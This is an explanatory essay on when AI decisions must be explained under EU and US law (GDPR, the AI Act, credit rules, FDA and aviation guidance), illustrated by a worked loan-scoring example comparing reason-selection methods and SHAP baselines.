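Buijsman proposes an alternative in which an opaque system assists with a decision that a person can explain without referring to the system. For example, a system might flag a loan application for review, and a loan officer might then find that the applicant's debts exceed the bank's limit. The debts are a real reason if the officer would have refused anyone with the same debts. But if she looks for a reason only because the system has already recommended refusal, her explanation may be no more faithful than the ones Zerilli and colleagues describe.

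### When a record can stand in for an explanation

Where faults can do serious harm, a track record can be enough to justify trust if it is long enough to show that failures are as rare as people need them to be, and if the system and its surroundings stay much the same. Breast screening comes close to meeting these conditions, because doctors already miss a fair number of cancers and a trial can show whether AI does better. Driverless taxis also come close for injuries, though not yet for deaths. When the acceptable failure rate is too low to measure, engineers need other evidence, such as a formal proof or knowledge of how the system could fail. People who are owed reasons for a decision still need them, however good the record is.

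A record of good predictions isn't enough to justify trusting a system when it proposes a causal relationship, since a model can predict well from correlations that aren't causal. A record of successful interventions is more useful. If 30 of the last 100 drugs a system proposed worked in trials, compared with 10 in 100 from other sources, a company has a good reason to test the system's next proposal. But that drug still has about a 70 per cent chance of failing, so doctors shouldn't prescribe it until it has passed its own trial.

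A good record is least able to replace an explanation when the task is new reasoning, because each argument may fail in its own way and later work builds on it. Suppose 95 per cent of a system's proofs are correct and the errors are independent. If a theorem depends on ten of these proofs, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 60 per cent. Mathematicians therefore need to check each proof, either by reading it or with a proof checker. If an argument about the economy or a new disease can't be checked this way, a good record is a reason to take it seriously, but readers still need to see the evidence and how the conclusion follows from it.

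## What do laws and regulators require to be explained?

When a bank refuses someone a loan, European and American law both require it to explain why, but the explanations they require differ. Other rules require explanations for the people who operate AI systems and for the authorities that supervise them. Almost all these rules concern decisions or equipment that could harm somebody, and none is aimed at systems that propose theories or proofs.

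### Automated decisions in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this required an explanation of the person's own case or only a general description of the system.

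The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this question in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian phone operator had turned down a customer because of an automated assessment by a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, so she had an obvious reason to ask why. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR because it neither explained the assessment nor properly justified withholding an explanation.

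A court in Vienna then had to enforce that decision and needed to know what the agency must disclose. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the court thought the customer should get at least the data used, the mathematical formula behind the score and the values the agency had assigned.

*ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, from datenschutz notizen, quotes the Court of Justice's requirement that a credit agency explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. Giving her the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Miller found that people usually want this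 kind of comparison.

Companies can't refuse to give an explanation simply because it would reveal a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

The word "solely" still leaves a gap, because Article 22 doesn't apply if a loan officer makes the decision and treats the model's output as one consideration among several. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency therefore still has its duties when a bank officer approves loans by simply following the score.

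A newer EU directive on consumer loans goes further. It covers any assessment of a borrower that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The borrower can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part, and can have a human review the decision. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

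### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, even when a decision isn't fully automated. The right, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions based on the output of "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask whoever used the system to explain its role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

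This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A refused borrower would therefore usually rely on the GDPR or the credit directive. Article 86 matters more to someone like a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had looked at an AI system's ranking.

It is unclear whether that applicant can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, shortly after an amending law, the AI Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*; European Parliament and Council, 2026), postponed parts of it. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. An employer could argue that no hiring system is legally high-risk before then. The applicant could reply that lawmakers postponed the duties attached to such systems and chose not to postpone her right.

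The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems from the Act if they are already on the market or in use when the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that installs a hiring system in 2026 and never significantly changes it might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

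The applicant also has to ask for the explanation, and she might not if she doesn't know AI was involved. The Act has a separate duty to tell her, but it is in the postponed part, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists it as having a grace period.

BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, wants official guidelines that make Article 86 more demanding. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (BEUC, 2026), it argues that companies should offer explanations without waiting for a request, and give reasons if they refuse one. It also says explanations should help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so that they can complain. This would make the right more useful, but it requires much more than explaining the main elements of a decision.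 For example, a rejected applicant could know why the system ranked her low without knowing whether anyone had checked its training data.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Its implementing regulation requires the statement of reasons to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender can't just cite its internal standards or tell the applicant that her score was too low. The duty is the same whether a person or a program made the decision, as Robbins argues it should be.

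According to the regulation's official interpretation, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the length was too short.

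The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules for many lenders, applied them to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender isn't excused from giving its reasons because its model is too complex for it to identify them. In 2023 it warned lenders not to choose the nearest item on a standard checklist if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. The circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw, but the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the act and the regulation.

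### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's computer scores loan applications by adding up points for five factors, with a pass mark of 60. It refuses an applicant who gets 56. The table compares her points with the averages for people who only just passed and for everyone who applied.

| Factor | Her points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 17 | 25 |
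| Credit card balances | 6 | 14 | 13 |
| Length of credit history | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| Record of missed payments | 18 | 11 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 56 | 61 | 72 |

The official interpretation of the American rule accepts two ways of finding the principal reasons. The bank can look for the factors on which she fell furthest below applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below all applicants. If the bank decides to give two reasons, the first method yields her card balances (8 points short) and her credit history (5 short). The second yields her income (10 short) and her card balances (7 short).

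Either list can satisfy the American rule if the two factors on it really are the principal ones. But an applicant may conclude from the second list that she needs a much better-paid job. If she gets the first, she may never suspect that her income counted against her.

For a points system like this one, the second method gives the same result as SHAP with all applicants as the baseline:

φᵢ = her points for factor i − average points for factor i

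The formula is this simple because revealing a factor changes the total by the same amount whatever the order. Her shares are −10, −7, −3, +3 and +1, which add up to −16, the difference between her total and the average. The first method is the same calculation with a different baseline. The bank therefore can't use SHAP to decide which list to send, because somebody has to choose the baseline first.

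In the EU, a bare list of two factors probably isn't enough. It doesn't tell the applicant which other data the bank used, such as her good payment record, or how the bank used any of them. A better answer would name all five factors, explain that each one earns points, and give her total and the pass mark. It could add that card balances below half her limits would have earned her another 5 points, enough for the bank to approve the loan. The CJEU says only that this last kind of information could be appropriate, so a bank might be able to comply without it. The ruling doesn't specify how much detail is enough, so national courts and regulators will have to work that out.

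If Article 86 applied to this loan, the list would cover some of the main elements of the decision but not the system's role in it. A list is also not enough under the credit directive, which requires the bank to explain the logic and risks of the automated processing.

Similarly, an explanation that works well in the EU could break the American rule. Suppose the bank tells her only that lower card balances would have changed the result. That is true and useful, but if her credit history was also a principal reason, an American lender must include it too. American law doesn't require the bank to tell her what change would have been enough, though that is probably what she most wants to know.

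### What operators need to understand

The AI Act also requires explanations for the people who use high-risk systems in their work. *Article 13*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires such systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". *Recital 72*, on the same site, gives the opacity and complexity of some systems as the reason. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, under other EU laws.

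Article 13 requires instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable", information relevant to explaining its output. It doesn't require the developer to use an interpretable model or any particular explanation method. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* describes explanation techniques as one way to meet parts of the article. A developer could plausibly meet much of the article with good instructions and an honest report of test results.

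Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, developers must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on such output. But knowing about overreliance may not prevent it, just as learning about a classifier's limitations didn't make Ventura's participants trust it less. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers catch the system's mistakes, which would test the oversight more directly.

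In the United States, whether medical software needs oversight from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends partly on whether its recommendations can be explained. Under a 2016 law, software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the doctor can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on them. The FDA recommends giving her a plain-language description of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of its validation.

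A developer whose software doesn't let doctors review the basis for its advice can still sell it, but has to follow the rules for medical devices, which often means showing the FDA evidence that the software is safe and works. Letting developers choose between a check by doctors and a check by the regulator is sensible if doctors really can check the advice. If a program recommends a drug because of a published guideline and two test results, a doctor can look up the guideline and see whether the results are right. If it gives her a list of 40 weighted factors, she can read all of them and still be unable to judge the recommendation.

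Many AI systems fail the exemption's other conditions, however well they explain themselves. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so adding a heat map to a skin-lesion classifier wouldn't exempt it. The FDA's 2022 guidance also treated software as a device if it raises an alarm about a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, partly because doctors may not have time to review the basis of an urgent warning.

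The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Doctors must still be able to review the basis for the advice. A single recommendation may be harder to question than a list of options, so the doctor's review matters more.

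### What authorities can demand

Authorities can often demand much more explanation than an applicant or operator can. The Omnibus lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems, order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". The office can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. During an inspection, it can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover to make a company correct its explanations. A company therefore takes a considerable risk if it gives the office a plausible but unfaithful account.

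These powers don't extend to most banks' lending models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the office supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and systems made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on. National authorities are responsible for most other systems. In mid-2026, the forum counted only five countries that had notified the Commission of a contact point for this work without reservations. Three more were awaiting a final national decision. Someone with a complaint about automated credit scoring can still go to a data protection authority, because the GDPR doesn't depend on these appointments.

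Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine learning guidance in 2024. The guidance sets objectives for developers seeking certification, but it isn't legally binding. In November 2025, the agency proposed more formal specifications based on this work.

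EASA asks developers to work out who needs an explanation and what each person needs it for. Engineers and certifiers need to understand how a system behaves before anyone flies with it, and accident investigators need recorded data to reconstruct what it did. Pilots need explanations that are clear, relevant and available at the right moment. During a collision warning, a pilot may need almost no explanation, since stopping to read one may mean reacting too late. Doshi-Velez and Kim's claim that collision avoidance needs no explanation is therefore reasonable for the pilot in those few seconds, but not for the people who certify the system.

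In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that set the pattern for supervising models in American banking. It asked banks to have each model challenged by competent people who hadn't built it and had enough influence to get it changed. Banks had to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it operates, its limitations and its main assumptions. They also had to compare its predictions with actual outcomes and keep monitoring it in use. Supervisors thus expected both an explanation of the model and evidence of how it performed, and treated neither as a substitute for the other.

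### Can explanation methods supply what the law asks for?

Both the American rule and the Court of Justice require the reasons behind the actual decision, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation doesn't satisfy either. A bank can easily meet this requirement with a readable points system, but if it uses a neural network, it has to use a post-hoc method, and the most popular ones can misdescribe a model. The law doesn't specify how closely a post-hoc explanation has to match the model or how to measure the match.

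The Court of Justice suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. That explanation is easier to give faithfully, because the bank only has to change one of the applicant's details and run the model again. The answer is exact as long as the model stays the same.

Such an answer can still mislead by omission. If a model has 40 inputs, the bank could test changes to any one of them or to any of 780 pairs, and it decides which results to report. Suppose the model also penalises applicants from certain postcodes. The bank could truthfully tell a refused applicant that a higher income would have changed the result, without mentioning that a different postcode would have too. In the EU, this would fall short of the bank's duty to let her understand which of her data it used. But she would struggle to discover the omission, because she can't run the model.

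An authority with access to the model could discover this if it thought to test postcodes. It could take 1,000 refused applicants, change only their postcodes to ones the model doesn't penalise, and run the model again. If 150 of them pass, postcode decided the outcome in those 150 cases, and the authority can check how many of those applicants' letters mentioned it. This test would catch a false or incomplete explanation that no single applicant could recognise.
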